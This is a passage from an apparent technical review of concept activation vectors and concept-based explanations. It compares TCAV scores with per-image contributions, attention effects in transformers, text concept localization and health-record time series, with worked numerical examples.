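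In correctly classified photographs, the concept with the largest contribution was present only 55% of the time. For a photograph of an American redstart with a black throat, the model ranked "white throat" first. An absent concept can legitimately matter, although Aysel and colleagues treat such cases as errors. If "white throat" has a negative weight for the redstart and a negative score in the photograph, their product is positive, so the missing white throat supports the prediction. A label such as "no white throat" would make this clear to the user.

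Absent concepts could also explain some of the poor localization, since a map for "white throat" shouldn't highlight a black one, but most of the misses must have another cause. The concepts with the highest scores, shown in the last column of the table, were present in 84% of the images. Their maps still highlighted the right part only slightly more often, and less often when the region was half the image.

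Aysel and colleagues suggest that the concepts are too strongly correlated. If most birds with grey legs in the example pictures also share a body shape or wing pattern, a CAV can separate the pictures by those features without representing legs. Swapping the background would not reveal this, because the misleading features are on the bird. The example pictures would need to include birds that differ only in their legs, or outlines of the legs.

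### Whole objects and medical artifacts

Elisha and colleagues use outlines of parts to make the vectors for *ConEx*, but their localization test uses masks of whole objects. On a set of everyday photographs, the final *ConEx* heatmaps had a mean IoU of 0.76 for ResNet50, compared with 0.75 for Iterated Integrated Attributions and 0.58 for Grad-CAM. For the two other networks, *ConEx* scored 0.72 and 0.74, and Iterated Integrated Attributions scored 0.69 and 0.72.

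These scores are weak evidence of whether the map for "yellow beak" finds the beak. The test uses the sum of all the concept maps, and a map that covered the whole bird would raise the score. The ImageNet results give some reason to suspect that this happens. The outlines of the selected concepts covered only 37% of the object on average, so heatmaps confined to those outlines would probably have overlapped much less with the object masks than the actual ones did.

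A high score can also conflict with faithfulness. If a network recognises buffalo by the grass, an accurate contribution map should be bright on the grass and overlap little with the buffalo. Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that good segmentation does not guarantee a good explanation. Concept maps do not have this problem when the mask shows the concept itself.

Medical artifacts are a more favourable case because they are distinct objects that are not part of the patient's body. The maps in *Reveal to Revise* locate artifacts in photographs of skin lesions, and also the letter "L" that marks some X-rays in a dataset for estimating bone age. The paper shows heatmaps for 36 images of each artifact, so readers can judge the failures better than they could from two or three chosen examples. The researchers used different layers for different artifacts, and the maps for the "L" and for rulers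 came from the last convolutional layer. A poor map from one layer is therefore not evidence that the network fails to detect the artifact.

Precision matters more here than in most uses, because Pahde and colleagues turn such heatmaps into masks for retraining. If a mask misses half of a ruler, the network can keep using that half, and if it spills onto the lesion, retraining may teach the network to ignore part of the disease. They set the threshold with Otsu's method, so the masked region can be large for a ruler and small for a skin marker. This avoids the ceiling that a fixed 2% cut imposed on SCDB.

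### Finding the cause of a miss

If the map for "striped" is bright on the grass in the zoo photograph and dark on the zebra, an analyst can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time.

The analyst can check whether the network detects stripes by testing the concept classifier on striped and plain objects with the same range of backgrounds. If accuracy is near 50% in every layer, even with plenty of examples, the network probably does not represent the concept as a direction, and a different map would not help. The network may still represent the concept in a more complicated way that no CAV can capture.

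If the classifier does well on this test, the next suspect is the vector. The analyst can score photographs of grass without any striped objects. High scores would mean that the vector includes grass, most likely because the striped example pictures contained more of it than the random ones. The best remedy is to add random pictures with grass and make the vector again. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried removing the unwanted part directly. With both vectors scaled to length 1, they subtracted the direction of the false-positive CAV, $v_{\text{fp}}$:

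$$v_{\text{new}} = v_C - (v_{\text{fp}} \cdot v_C) \, v_{\text{fp}} .$$

For "car", artificial images optimised to match the new vector contained much less road and vegetation. The subtraction also removes real features of the concept that the false positives share, such as the wheels of a bus, so the analyst should check that the new vector still detects cars.

To test the map, the analyst covers the grass in the photograph and scores it again with the same vector. If the concept score falls, the grass did raise it, so the map is correct and the vector is faulty. If the score stays the same, the map has misplaced the evidence. This can easily happen on a coarse grid, because a cell over the grass may respond to the zebra's legs next to it. A map from an earlier layer, or one made by covering small patches, might then locate the stripes correctly.

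The causes can also occur together. The network that Lucieri and colleagues examined seems not to distinguish sideburns from beards, so example pictures of sideburns produce a vector for beards. Better examples might not correct this vector, so the practical solution is to rename it "facial hair".

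## Whether single-example scores agree with class-level scores

Most networks that people want to explain have no planted cues, and most concepts have no annotated masks. But for any network, one can average a concept's contributions over many images of a class and compare the average with the TCAV score. The average and the TCAV score can disagree even when both are correct, because they summarise different quantities.

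### Averaging and counting

Schrouff and colleagues turn Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS) into a class score by taking the mean over $n$ images of the class:

$$\text{TCAV}^{\text{ICS}}_{C,k} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{ICS}_{C,k}(x_i) .$$

De Santis and colleagues average the contributions from *Visual-TCAV* in the same way, so large contributions affect the result more than small ones, whereas every image counts equally in a TCAV score.

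Suppose concept A contributes +0.001 to the "zebra" output in nine photographs and −0.2 in a tenth, while concept B contributes +0.3 in all ten. The fraction of photographs with a positive contribution is 0.9 for A and 1.0 for B, so by this measure the concepts look almost equally important. But the mean contribution is about −0.019 for A and 0.3 for B.

The mean also has a weakness, because one photograph determines its sign for concept A. Without that photograph, the mean would be +0.001. A plot of all ten contributions would show this.

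TCAV also counts the signs of derivatives, not of contributions. An ICS contribution is the image's displacement along the CAV multiplied by the average derivative. Suppose the derivative is 0.5 for both concepts, at each photograph and along the path from the baseline. Concept A's displacement is 0.002 in nine photographs and −0.4 in the tenth, which has less of the concept than the baseline does. Concept B's displacement is 0.6 in all ten photographs.

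| Summary of the ten photographs | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive sensitivities (TCAV score) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean sensitivity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of positive contributions | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Mean contribution | −0.019 | 0.3 |

The two concepts also have equal mean sensitivities, so taking magnitudes into account does not separate them. They differ in how much of each concept the photographs contain. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) draws the same distinction by relating TCAV to the plain gradient and the averaged ICS to integrated gradients. *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) combines the two approaches by using integrated gradients in TCAV's count of positive values, which is closest to the third row.

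The two measures can even have opposite signs for a whole class. With the maximum-entropy baseline in the last layer of a two-class network, ICS is the squared cosine between the CAV and the class weights, multiplied by the output's distance from 0.5. If "dotted" has a cosine of −0.5 with the "zebra" weights, its TCAV score is 0, but its contribution in a photograph with an output of 0.95 is 0.25 × 0.45, or about +0.11. The contribution is positive because the photograph has fewer dots than the neutral baseline, and having fewer dots supports "zebra".

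The smooth count that Schnoor and colleagues propose might look like a compromise between counting and averaging. They divide each image's sensitivity $S_i$ by its standard error $\tau_i$, which they estimate from the variability of the CAV, and average the results after converting them to values between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right) .$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under their assumptions, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A sensitivity of 0.001 counts as 0.54 if its standard error is 0.01, but as almost exactly 1 if its standard error is 0.0001. The size of a sensitivity therefore matters only relative to its uncertainty, and a tiny effect can count almost fully if the CAV is precise enough.

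### Testing a score against chance

An analyst also needs to know what scores a meaningless direction would give. Kim and colleagues describe testing TCAV scores against 0.5, but their published code compares them with the scores of random CAVs, as Schrouff and colleagues point out.

The choice matters because a test against 0.5 can detect a very weak tendency. Suppose 280 of 500 CAVs give a TCAV score of 1 and the other 220 give 0. The average is 0.56, and a standard t-test rejects 0.5 with a p-value below 0.01, even though the concept appears to help under some CAVs and hurt under others.

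Schrouff and colleagues use a permutation test, which works for one image as well as for a class:

1. Resample the example pictures 100 times and make a CAV from each resample.
2. For each resample, shuffle the concept and non-concept labels ten times, making a new CAV each time. This gives 1,000 CAVs that represent no particular concept.
3. Test all the CAVs on new pictures. Keep the concept only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled CAVs separate the pictures as well as the real ones do.
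4. Compute the scores with both kinds of CAV and compare the two distributions.

To test one photograph, the analyst compares its real ICS scores with the scores from the shuffled CAVs, which form the null distribution. For a class, the analyst first averages the scores over its images. If the real scores overlap with the null distribution, the data do not show that the concept contributed anything.

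Testing many photographs calls for a stricter threshold. Five concepts and 100 photographs make 500 tests, and about 25 would pass at the 5% level by chance. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would lower it to 0.0001. But 1,000 shuffled CAVs cannot give a p-value much below 0.001, so the analyst would need at least ten times as many.

The test cannot expose a CAV that has picked up grass along with stripes, because shuffling the labels breaks both links.

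Scores for single images can be more reproducible than the class's TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of one image's sensitivity shrinks at the same rate as the CAV's as the number of random examples grows, even where the TCAV score stays unstable. The variance of the mean sensitivity shrinks at this rate too, because the mean is the dot product of the CAV with the class's average gradient. ICS also changes smoothly with the CAV, so its variance should shrink similarly. For these scores, using all the random examples to train one CAV is probably better than dividing them among several.

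### Zebras and basketball games

Schrouff and colleagues compared the two class scores, TCAV and ICS, on 100 photographs of zebras, using the last layer of the EfficientNet-B3 network and a white image as the baseline. Both scores were high for "striped". They also agreed on "horse" and on "zebra" itself, which the researchers included as a check. In three other networks, both scores again ranked "zebra" first, "striped" second and "horse" third.

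TCAV and ICS gave different results for "dotted" and "zigzagged". The TCAV scores were 0.176 and 0.0002, which would mean that these patterns count against "zebra". The ICS scores overlapped with the null distribution, both for the class and for the single photographs that the researchers examined.

Schrouff and colleagues suggest that ICS may be better at separating meaningful concepts from meaningless ones. Their tests on networks with planted cues support this, but nobody knows the correct answer for dots in this network. Both results could be right, because adding dots to a zebra might well lower the output even if dots contribute nothing in the actual photographs, which have hardly any. The baseline, a white image, has no dots either, so the displacement from it would be small.

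For the class "basketball", they tested four concepts from the game and two that describe the players. They made the "gender" CAV by contrasting pictures of men and women, and the "race" CAV by contrasting players with darker and lighter skin. They judged race from appearance, and gender from appearance, captions and web links.

| Concept | Accuracy of the concept classifier | TCAV score | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|
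| Ball | about 99% | 1 | Highest |
| Hoop | about 99% | 1 | Second |
| Floor, jersey | about 99% | 1 | Lower |
| Gender | 94% | 0.85 | Matches the null distribution |
| Race | 75% | 0.91 | Matches the null distribution |

ICS ranks the four game concepts, while TCAV gives them all the same score. More importantly, an auditor would suspect from the TCAV scores alone that the network relies on gender and race, but would find no evidence of this in the ICS scores alone. Kim and colleagues had earlier reported signs of racial bias for this class.

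Schrouff and colleagues also tested the network on a few pictures with strong minority attributes, and it classified them correctly. They warn that none of these results proves the model unbiased. The warning should be taken seriously, partly because the "race" CAV was the least accurate of the six, and a poor CAV lowers ICS more than it lowers the TCAV score, which stays high as long as the sign of the derivative is right.

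The test also used only pictures of basketball, so no average over them would reveal whether the network wrongly labels a portrait of a Black man "basketball". Comparing the network's mistakes on pictures of different groups would be a more direct test of bias.

Both kinds of score use the same scale, so a photograph can be compared with its class. In one close-up of a zebra, "striped" scored higher than it typically did for the class. When the animal was far from the camera, "striped" scored lower and "horse" scored higher. The basketball scores also varied with what was visible, such as how much of the floor or jersey a picture showed. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples do not show how often the comparison gives sensible results.

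### Which images go into the average

The same contributions can produce different class scores depending on which images the analyst includes. For a concept that belongs to the class, such as "striped" for zebras, De Santis and colleagues average over 200 images of the class. For a concept that appears only in some images of the class, they use only those images, such as church interiors for "pews" and "fresco" and exteriors for "steeple".

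Their average therefore measures how much the concept contributes when it is present, regardless of how often that happens. To get the average over the whole class, let $q$ be the share of images that contain the concept, $m_1$ its mean contribution in those images and $m_0$ its mean contribution in the others:

$$\text{class mean} = q \, m_1 + (1 - q) \, m_0 .$$

In *Visual-TCAV*, $m_0$ should be close to zero, because the concept map is dark where the network does not detect the concept. With invented numbers for churches, the order of two concepts can reverse:

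| Concept | Share of church photographs | Mean where present | Mean over all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pews | 20% | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Steeple | 70% | 0.15 | 0.105 |

Pews matter more to a prediction that involves them, but steeples account for more of the class's predictions overall. Reporting $q$ and $m_1$ separately would show both. With ICS, $m_0$ can be clearly negative, because an image with less of the concept than the baseline may lose support for the class, so leaving out such images can change the sign of the average.

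The choice of photographs in a dataset also affects the average scores. Schrouff and colleagues report that many ImageNet pictures in the class "basketball" show only a ball. This may help explain why "ball" had the highest average. In a collection of match photographs, "jersey" and "floor" might score higher, even with the same network.

*ConEx* averages over all images of a class. For each image, Elisha and colleagues add up the concept importance map over all positions, and then take the mean over the class's images, $\mathcal{D}_k$:

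$$G_{C,k} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_k|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_k} \sum_{i,j} \text{CIM}_{ij}(x) .$$

This score combines how often a concept appears with how much it contributes. A concept that appears in 15% of images, with a relevance total of 2 in each, gets the same score, 0.3, as one that appears in every image with a total of 0.3. Images with large relevance totals also affect this score more than they affect the one in *Visual-TCAV*, which rescales the evidence in each image before averaging.

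*ConEx* uses masking weights in its heatmaps for single images but not in its formula for class scores. Two redundant concepts can therefore have high class scores even though the weights almost remove them from the heatmaps. A user who compared the scores with the heatmaps might mistake this difference between the formulas for an inconsistency in the network.

### Stability across layers and CAVs

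A mismatch between a single-example score and a TCAV score may also come from using different layers. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, examined how much TCAV scores vary between layers and between CAVs. They start from the penultimate layer, where every image has the same sensitivity, $w_k \cdot v_C$, with $w_k$ standing for the class's weights. The TCAV score for one CAV can therefore only be 0 or 1:

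$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_k \cdot v_C > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A score of 0.8 from this layer can only be an average over CAVs, 80% of which point towards the class. It cannot mean that the concept helps in 80% of the images. The exception is a multi-class network whose derivatives use probabilities, because the signs of the derivatives can then vary between images.

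The penultimate score takes little compute because it requires no gradients for individual images. Aslam and colleagues tested whether it can replace the scores of earlier layers. They measured the agreement between layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference in TCAV score, using 50 combinations of class and concept in three image networks, as well as a text classifier. The table shows the agreement in ResNet50 for skin lesions and for ImageNet.

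| Layers before the penultimate one | Skin lesions, difference of means | Skin lesions, support vector machine | ImageNet, difference of means | ImageNet, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

If the penultimate layer's score is 0 or 1 and an earlier layer's score is a neutral 0.5, the agreement is 0.5. An agreement of 0.24 therefore means the earlier layer's scores were mostly the opposite of the penultimate layer's. Aslam and colleagues found agreement above 0.75 in most cases up to four layers back, but they recommend the support vector machine for ImageNet. Their ImageNet test covered only one concept, "stripes", in a few animal classes, so it is unclear whether the exception applies to other concepts or classes.

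The difference of means also made the scores more stable from one CAV to the next, lowering their standard deviation in 11 of 13 combinations of network and dataset. In a network that classifies hair colour, it gave an average TCAV score of 1.00 for "necktie" and the class "not blond" in every layer tested, with no variation. With support vector machines, the scores in one layer of InceptionV3 had an average of 0.533 and a standard deviation of 0.507 over 30 CAVs. Sixteen scores of 1 and fourteen of 0 would produce exactly these figures, so the average reflects CAVs that gave opposite results rather than a weak effect.

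A concept's contributions may differ between layers even where its TCAV scores agree. In *Visual-TCAV*, average contributions usually peak in the final layer, but "dimples" and "spherical" contributed more to "golf ball" in some earlier layers.

An analyst who uses the penultimate layer for ICS should not expect its TCAV score to confirm differences between photographs.

### What the TCAV score still answers

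The TCAV score is useful when people want to know what slightly more of a concept would do. An engineer who wants to know whether neckties would push a hair-colour classifier towards "not blond" needs the sensitivity. The average contribution of neckties over the test photographs could be close to zero simply because few of them show one.

De Santis and colleagues also consider TCAV useful for showing whether a network has learned to associate a concept with a class. It needs no baseline, and the choice of baseline changed the ICS results considerably. Kim and colleagues wanted a class-level measure partly because explanations of single images can contradict one another and reduce users' trust. However, a TCAV score of 0.8 does not resolve such contradictions, because the sensitivity is still not positive for 20% of the class's examples.

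The score is a derivative, so it describes only small changes and does not predict the effect of covering a plain horse in stripes. To keep some information about magnitude, Elisha and colleagues use the average cosine similarity between a CAV and the gradient of the class logit. For ResNet50, the average was 0.28 for *ConEx* and 0.23 for ACE. They treat a higher value as a sign of a better vector, but an accurate vector for a concept the network does not use should score close to zero.

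An analyst who reports a TCAV score beside an average contribution should compute both from the same images, layer and CAVs. Otherwise, a disagreement might come from those choices rather than from the difference between the effect of adding more of a concept and the effect of the concept already present.

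## Text, health records and image transformers

Convolutional networks provide the grid of positions that a concept map needs. In a sentence, the positions are words, and in a hospital record, they are hours. An image transformer cuts a photograph into square patches and also processes them as a sequence. In all three cases, the map becomes a list with one score per position.

### From a map to a list of scores

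A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits its input into tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word, and an image token is a patch. Each layer computes a separate list of activations, $z_i$, for every token $i$. The CAV has one weight for each entry in that list and is the same for all tokens, like a pooled CAV. The concept score of one token is

$$s_i = v_C \cdot z_i + b .$$

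If the score of the whole sentence is the average of its token scores, the list splits that score exactly.

The analyst can also remove one token at a time and record how far the sentence's score falls, which is the text equivalent of covering patches of an image.

The table shows the results of both methods for the sentence "The soup was not good" and the concept "complaint". The numbers are invented, and the bias is zero. The sentence's score is the average of the second column, 0.8.

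| Word | Concept score | Sentence score without the word | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| soup | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| was | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| not | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| good | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

"Good" has the highest concept score, but removing "not" has the largest effect. Both results can be right, because by this layer the network has combined the two words and stored the result at the position of "good". The dot product shows where the layer holds the evidence, and removing words shows which of them that evidence depends on. A reader who saw only the dot products might conclude that the network treats praise as a complaint.

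Removing words also has weaknesses. The drops in score add up to 2.0, not the original score of 0.8, so they do not divide that score among the words. Removal can break the grammar too, as in "The soup was not", and this may cause some of the drop.

### How attention moves evidence

Tokens exchange information through attention. In each layer, several units called heads update each token's activations by adding a weighted average of information from the other tokens. The network computes the weights separately for each input. In models that process text from left to right, such as Llama, a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. For example, "good" could pick up the meaning of a "not" that comes before it.

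Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, work out what this does to concept scores. They start with an idealised head whose weights depend only on the scores, and which copies the concept from token to token:

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij} s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}} .$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ puts on token $j$, $\gamma$ sets how strongly the weights depend on the concept, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the concept the head copies. Suppose the zoo photograph has ten patches, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$:

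| Patch | Score for "striped" before attention | After attention |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra's flank (one patch) | 2 | 2.97 |
| Zebra's legs (one patch) | 1 | 1.57 |
| Grass (eight patches) | 0 | 0.30 |

The grass now has a positive score, although it contains no stripes. A convolutional layer also mixes positions, but its filters cover only a small neighbourhood, so information about the stripes spreads gradually. Attention can spread that information across the whole image in one layer, so a bright patch in a transformer's map is weaker evidence that the concept is in that patch than it would be in a convolutional network's map.

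Elisha and colleagues therefore leave concept maps for image transformers to later work, and De Santis and colleagues also limit theirs to convolutional networks.

Elisha and colleagues make CAVs for image transformers, but use them only for class-level explanations. They take an intermediate layer and average the activations of the patches that overlap an outlined segment. They mask the area outside the outline for convolutional networks but not for transformers, so the patches inside it may already contain information from the background. The outline therefore probably keeps background information out of the CAV less effectively than it does in a convolutional network.

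### Evidence in the highest-scoring tokens

Attention also widens the differences between tokens. In the example, the gap between the legs and the grass grows from 1 to 1.27, while the gap between the flank and the legs grows from 1 to 1.39. Goldberg and colleagues proved that for this idealised head, a small gap grows by the factor

$$1 + \lambda \gamma \, \text{Var}_{\alpha}(s) ,$$

where the variance of the scores weights each token by the attention it receives. If a few tokens score much higher than the rest, gaps at the top grow fastest. After many layers, nearly all the attention goes to the most extreme tokens, the high-scoring tokens receive almost the same update, and the ratios between their scores approach 1. The researchers argue that real networks have too few layers and too much noise to reach that stage, so a small group of tokens stands out. They call these tokens SuperActivators.

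They also looked for such heads in three real models: CLIP, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and the text model Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Every concept had at least one head that roughly matched the idealised one, and the median concept had six. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, removing these heads narrowed the gap between the top 5% of tokens and typical tokens more than removing random heads did. Other parts of the network also affect the scores, but this is good evidence that the heads contribute to the pattern.

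Most tokens that show a concept do not score clearly higher than tokens from examples without it. Goldberg and colleagues compared patches that show a material, such as wood or leather, with patches from OpenSurfaces photographs without that material. Even in the best layer, only about 40% of the patches showing the material scored above the 98th percentile of the other patches. But most photographs with the material had at least one patch above that level.

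The comparison leaves out the other patches in photographs that show the material, because attention may have spread the concept to them. This gives a cleaner estimate of the background level, but locating a concept requires separating patches within the same photograph, which is probably harder.

A simple rule follows for deciding whether a concept is present: use the highest token score and ignore the rest. Goldberg and colleagues compared this rule with averaging the token scores, using the last token or a random one, training a separate vector on a representation of the whole input, and asking the model directly. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

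$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} .$$

The table shows the results for CAVs from linear classifiers in Llama.

| Data | Average of token scores | Best alternative | Highest token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, everyday photographs | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Pascal, objects and their parts | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces, materials | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| PERSUADE, student essays | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
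| El Capitan, software reviews | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions, Reddit comments | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The study covers both supervised CAVs and concepts discovered by clustering activations. Across these datasets, the highest score gave the best average result in 47 of 48 combinations of data, model and vector type. The advantage mostly disappeared for sparse autoencoders, another way of discovering concepts, possibly because their training already suppresses weak activations.

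The rule needs a cutoff, and it worked best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's tokens exceeded it. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the vectors for "animal" and "person" both highlighted the dog, but only "animal" had patches above its cutoff. Without a cutoff, the map would have suggested that the picture included a person.

SuperActivators show that a concept is present, but they don't cover all of it. Most inputs had at most about one SuperActivator for every five tokens that show the concept. For these inputs, a map of only the SuperActivators would have a recall of at most about 20% and an F1 of at most about 0.33, even if every SuperActivator were in the right place.

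### What counts as the right word

Checking where a concept is located requires a label for every token. For photographs, Goldberg and colleagues used existing outlines of objects and surfaces. For text, annotators had marked the passages containing a counterclaim or a rebuttal in the student essays and assigned topics to whole sentences in the software reviews.

Each Reddit comment had emotion labels only for the comment as a whole. To give the emotion a location, the researchers had GPT-4o write neutral sentences around each comment, then counted every token of the original comment as showing the emotion. One comment labeled "gratitude" reads "I didn't know that, thank you for teaching me something today!" A map that highlighted only "thank you" would seem sensible but get an F1 of 0.31, because it would find only 2 of the 11 words. Some of the apparent noise in text scores therefore comes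 from labels that count words such as "that" as showing the emotion.

Sarcasm is harder still, because often no single word makes a sentence sarcastic. Goldberg and colleagues used tweets that their writers had labeled as sarcastic, such as "the only thing I got from college is a caffeine addiction". GPT-4o again wrote literal sentences around each tweet. The sarcasm depends on the contrast between what people expect from college and what the writer got, but all 11 words get the same sarcasm label.

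The highest token score was the best way to detect sarcasm in only one of eight combinations of model and vector, although the margins of error overlapped in four of the others. With CAVs from linear classifiers in Qwen, the highest token score had an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.92 for a vector trained on the average activations of the whole text. The researchers do not know why it did worse, but they suspect artifacts in the generated text. This result would also be expected if the network represents sarcasm across the whole sentence.

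Another problem is that people wrote the sarcastic tweets and GPT-4o wrote the sentences around them, so a vector that separates human from machine writing would appear to locate sarcasm very well. Putting sincere tweets by people into the same kind of generated text would test for this.

### Locating a concept from its strongest tokens

Goldberg and colleagues also used SuperActivators to improve the maps. They average the activations of the SuperActivators in one input, $\mathcal{Z}(x)$, and use the result instead of the CAV:

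$$\mu_C(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}(x)|} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}(x)} z .$$

An attribution method then estimates how much each token contributes to the average similarity between the input's activations and this target. LIME, one of the nine methods tested, used tokens in place of superpixels. The table compares LIME maps with the plain dot product for each token, again with linear classifiers in Llama. The values are F1 scores against the token labels.

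| Data | Dot product with the CAV | LIME, CAV as the target | LIME, SuperActivators as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Pascal | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| PERSUADE | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| El Capitan | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| GoEmotions | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Sarcastic tweets | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The new target improved LIME on every dataset, and it matched or improved the nine attribution methods in 96% of combinations across the first six datasets. But many of the gains are small. For El Capitan, the difference of 0.02 is much smaller than the standard errors of about 0.10. The choice between LIME and the dot product matters more, but neither is consistently better. LIME was about twice as accurate for materials, while the dot product was clearly better for emotions. The dot product also needs only one run of the model.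 An analyst with some labeled examples should try both methods on them.

The target can also include information about things other than the concept. If a photograph shows a person at a stove, the strongest "person" patches may contain information about the kitchen, which will remain in their average. The researchers computed these maps only for inputs that contain the concept and have at least one SuperActivator, so the F1 scores do not show how the maps behave when the concept is absent.

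They also report better insertion and deletion scores with the new target. These scores track similarity to the target instead of a class probability, so they measure different quantities for the two targets. Activations are probably more similar to an average of activations from the same input than to a CAV, which could explain part of the improvement. With either target, the maps explain similarity to a concept, not the model's prediction.

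### Removing words and clauses

*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) locates concepts in a text by removing parts of it. The method works near the end of a classifier, where one list of activations represents the whole text and there are no scores for individual tokens. Removal also avoids tracing evidence back through the attention layers.

Their concepts are discovered and not supervised. They collect excerpts from texts that the model assigns to a class, arrange the activations in a matrix $A$, and factorise it into two matrices without negative values:

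$$A \approx U W^\top .$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and $U$ contains the amount of each concept in each excerpt. A person then names each concept by examining the words and clauses that matter most for it. The excerpts are sentences or whole texts, because Jourdan and colleagues consider one or two words too unfocused to convey an idea.

For a new text with activations $a$, they find the amount of one concept $w$ that best reproduces $a$. The solution is

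$$u = \max\Big(0, \frac{a \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\Big) ,$$

which is a rescaled dot product with negative values set to zero. They then blank out a word or a clause and record how far $u$ falls. A supervised CAV could take the place of $w$ without any other change to the procedure.

Removing clauses gives a coarser result than removing words, but it handles meanings that depend on several words. In the soup example, if we removed "not good" as a unit, we would attribute the complaint to the whole phrase and wouldn't have to decide which word expresses it.

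To test the locations, Jourdan and colleagues used 994 beer reviews in which people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. They trained a network based on the language model RoBERTa to predict only whether the overall mark was above 3 out of 5. With 20 concepts, the best match for each aspect had these results:

| Aspect | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 68% | 71% | 0.69 |
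| Aroma | 34% | 42% | 0.38 |
| Palate | 25% | 47% | 0.32 |
| Taste | 36% | 73% | 0.48 |

*COCKATIEL* had an average F1 of 0.47, compared with 0.41 for ConRAT, the best of the other methods. ConRAT trains a new model to select passages as it predicts. *COCKATIEL* had higher recall than ConRAT but slightly lower precision. For palate, three quarters of the highlighted text was about something else.

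These scores are probably too high, because Jourdan and colleagues used the same 994 reviews to choose the concept with the highest F1 for each aspect and to score it. Choosing the concepts on half of the reviews and testing them on the other half would remove this bias. The test also doesn't measure whether the model uses the concepts.

*COCKATIEL* separately measures how much the model uses each concept, by varying the amounts of the concepts and recording how much of the variation in the output comes from each one. On film reviews, removing concepts in order of their measured use lowered the output faster than removing them in random order. But the ranking applies to a whole class, so the method shows where a concept is in one review but not how much it contributed to that review's prediction.

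### Concept scores over time

In health records, locating a concept means finding when it appears. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) used supervised CAVs with recurrent networks, which process a record one step at a time and carry information forward. The activations at one hour can include information from any earlier hour but none from later ones, so a concept score may reflect an event from days before.

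To make a CAV, the researchers choose a time window in which the concept is present in some patients and absent in others. Activations from every step in the window gave vectors that worked better at other times than activations from the last step alone. The concept score then measures how far the activations have moved towards the concept over a fixed interval $\Delta$:

$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{(a_t - a_{t-\Delta}) \cdot v_C}{\lVert a_t - a_{t-\Delta} \rVert} .$$

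This formula detects changes better than lasting states. If an infection begins on Monday and the interval is 24 hours, the score may be high on Monday and near zero on Wednesday, even though the patient is still ill.

The researchers first tested the method on 10,000 artificial records of 100 steps each. Because they knew exactly when each concept began, these records allowed a much clearer test of timing than hospital records do. Each of two concepts added a wave to five of the ten measurements and determined one of two labels. The concept score was negative until the concept began, then rose sharply. Each label's conceptual sensitivity responded only to the concept that determined that label.

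They then trained a network on intensive-care records from a dataset of 47,296 adults to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. As a check, they made a CAV for kidney injury itself. In one patient, its score and the predicted risk both began to rise about 48 hours before the injury.

The CAVs for drugs were harder to interpret. For anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys, the average score was slightly higher just before a kidney injury than when patients received the drug. But patients who had not received it had similar scores shortly before their injuries. The vector may therefore partly represent approaching kidney injury, although both groups of example patients had kidney injuries.

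The vector for antibiotics, intended as a sign of infection, separated patients with only 61–65% accuracy. In one patient, its score rose close to the kidney injury rather than when treatment began. Mincu and colleagues conclude that the scores do not simply detect the drug. The training window may also have affected the timing, because it covered the 24 hours before the injury rather than the hours after the first dose. To find when an infection began, an analyst would need training examples centred on its onset.

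No CAV for "sex", which was not an input to the network, separated the patients better than chance. The researchers warn that this does not prove the network ignores sex, since the patients may have been too varied or the window badly chosen.

Mincu and colleagues also compute conceptual sensitivity at every hour, using the predicted probability. Saturation affects this measure too, so when a patient's predicted risk is very high, the measured sensitivity to an infection could be almost zero even if the infection caused the prediction. They suggest a version of integrated gradients for sequences, which could estimate how much a concept contributed to a rise in one patient's predicted risk.

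## User studies and case reports

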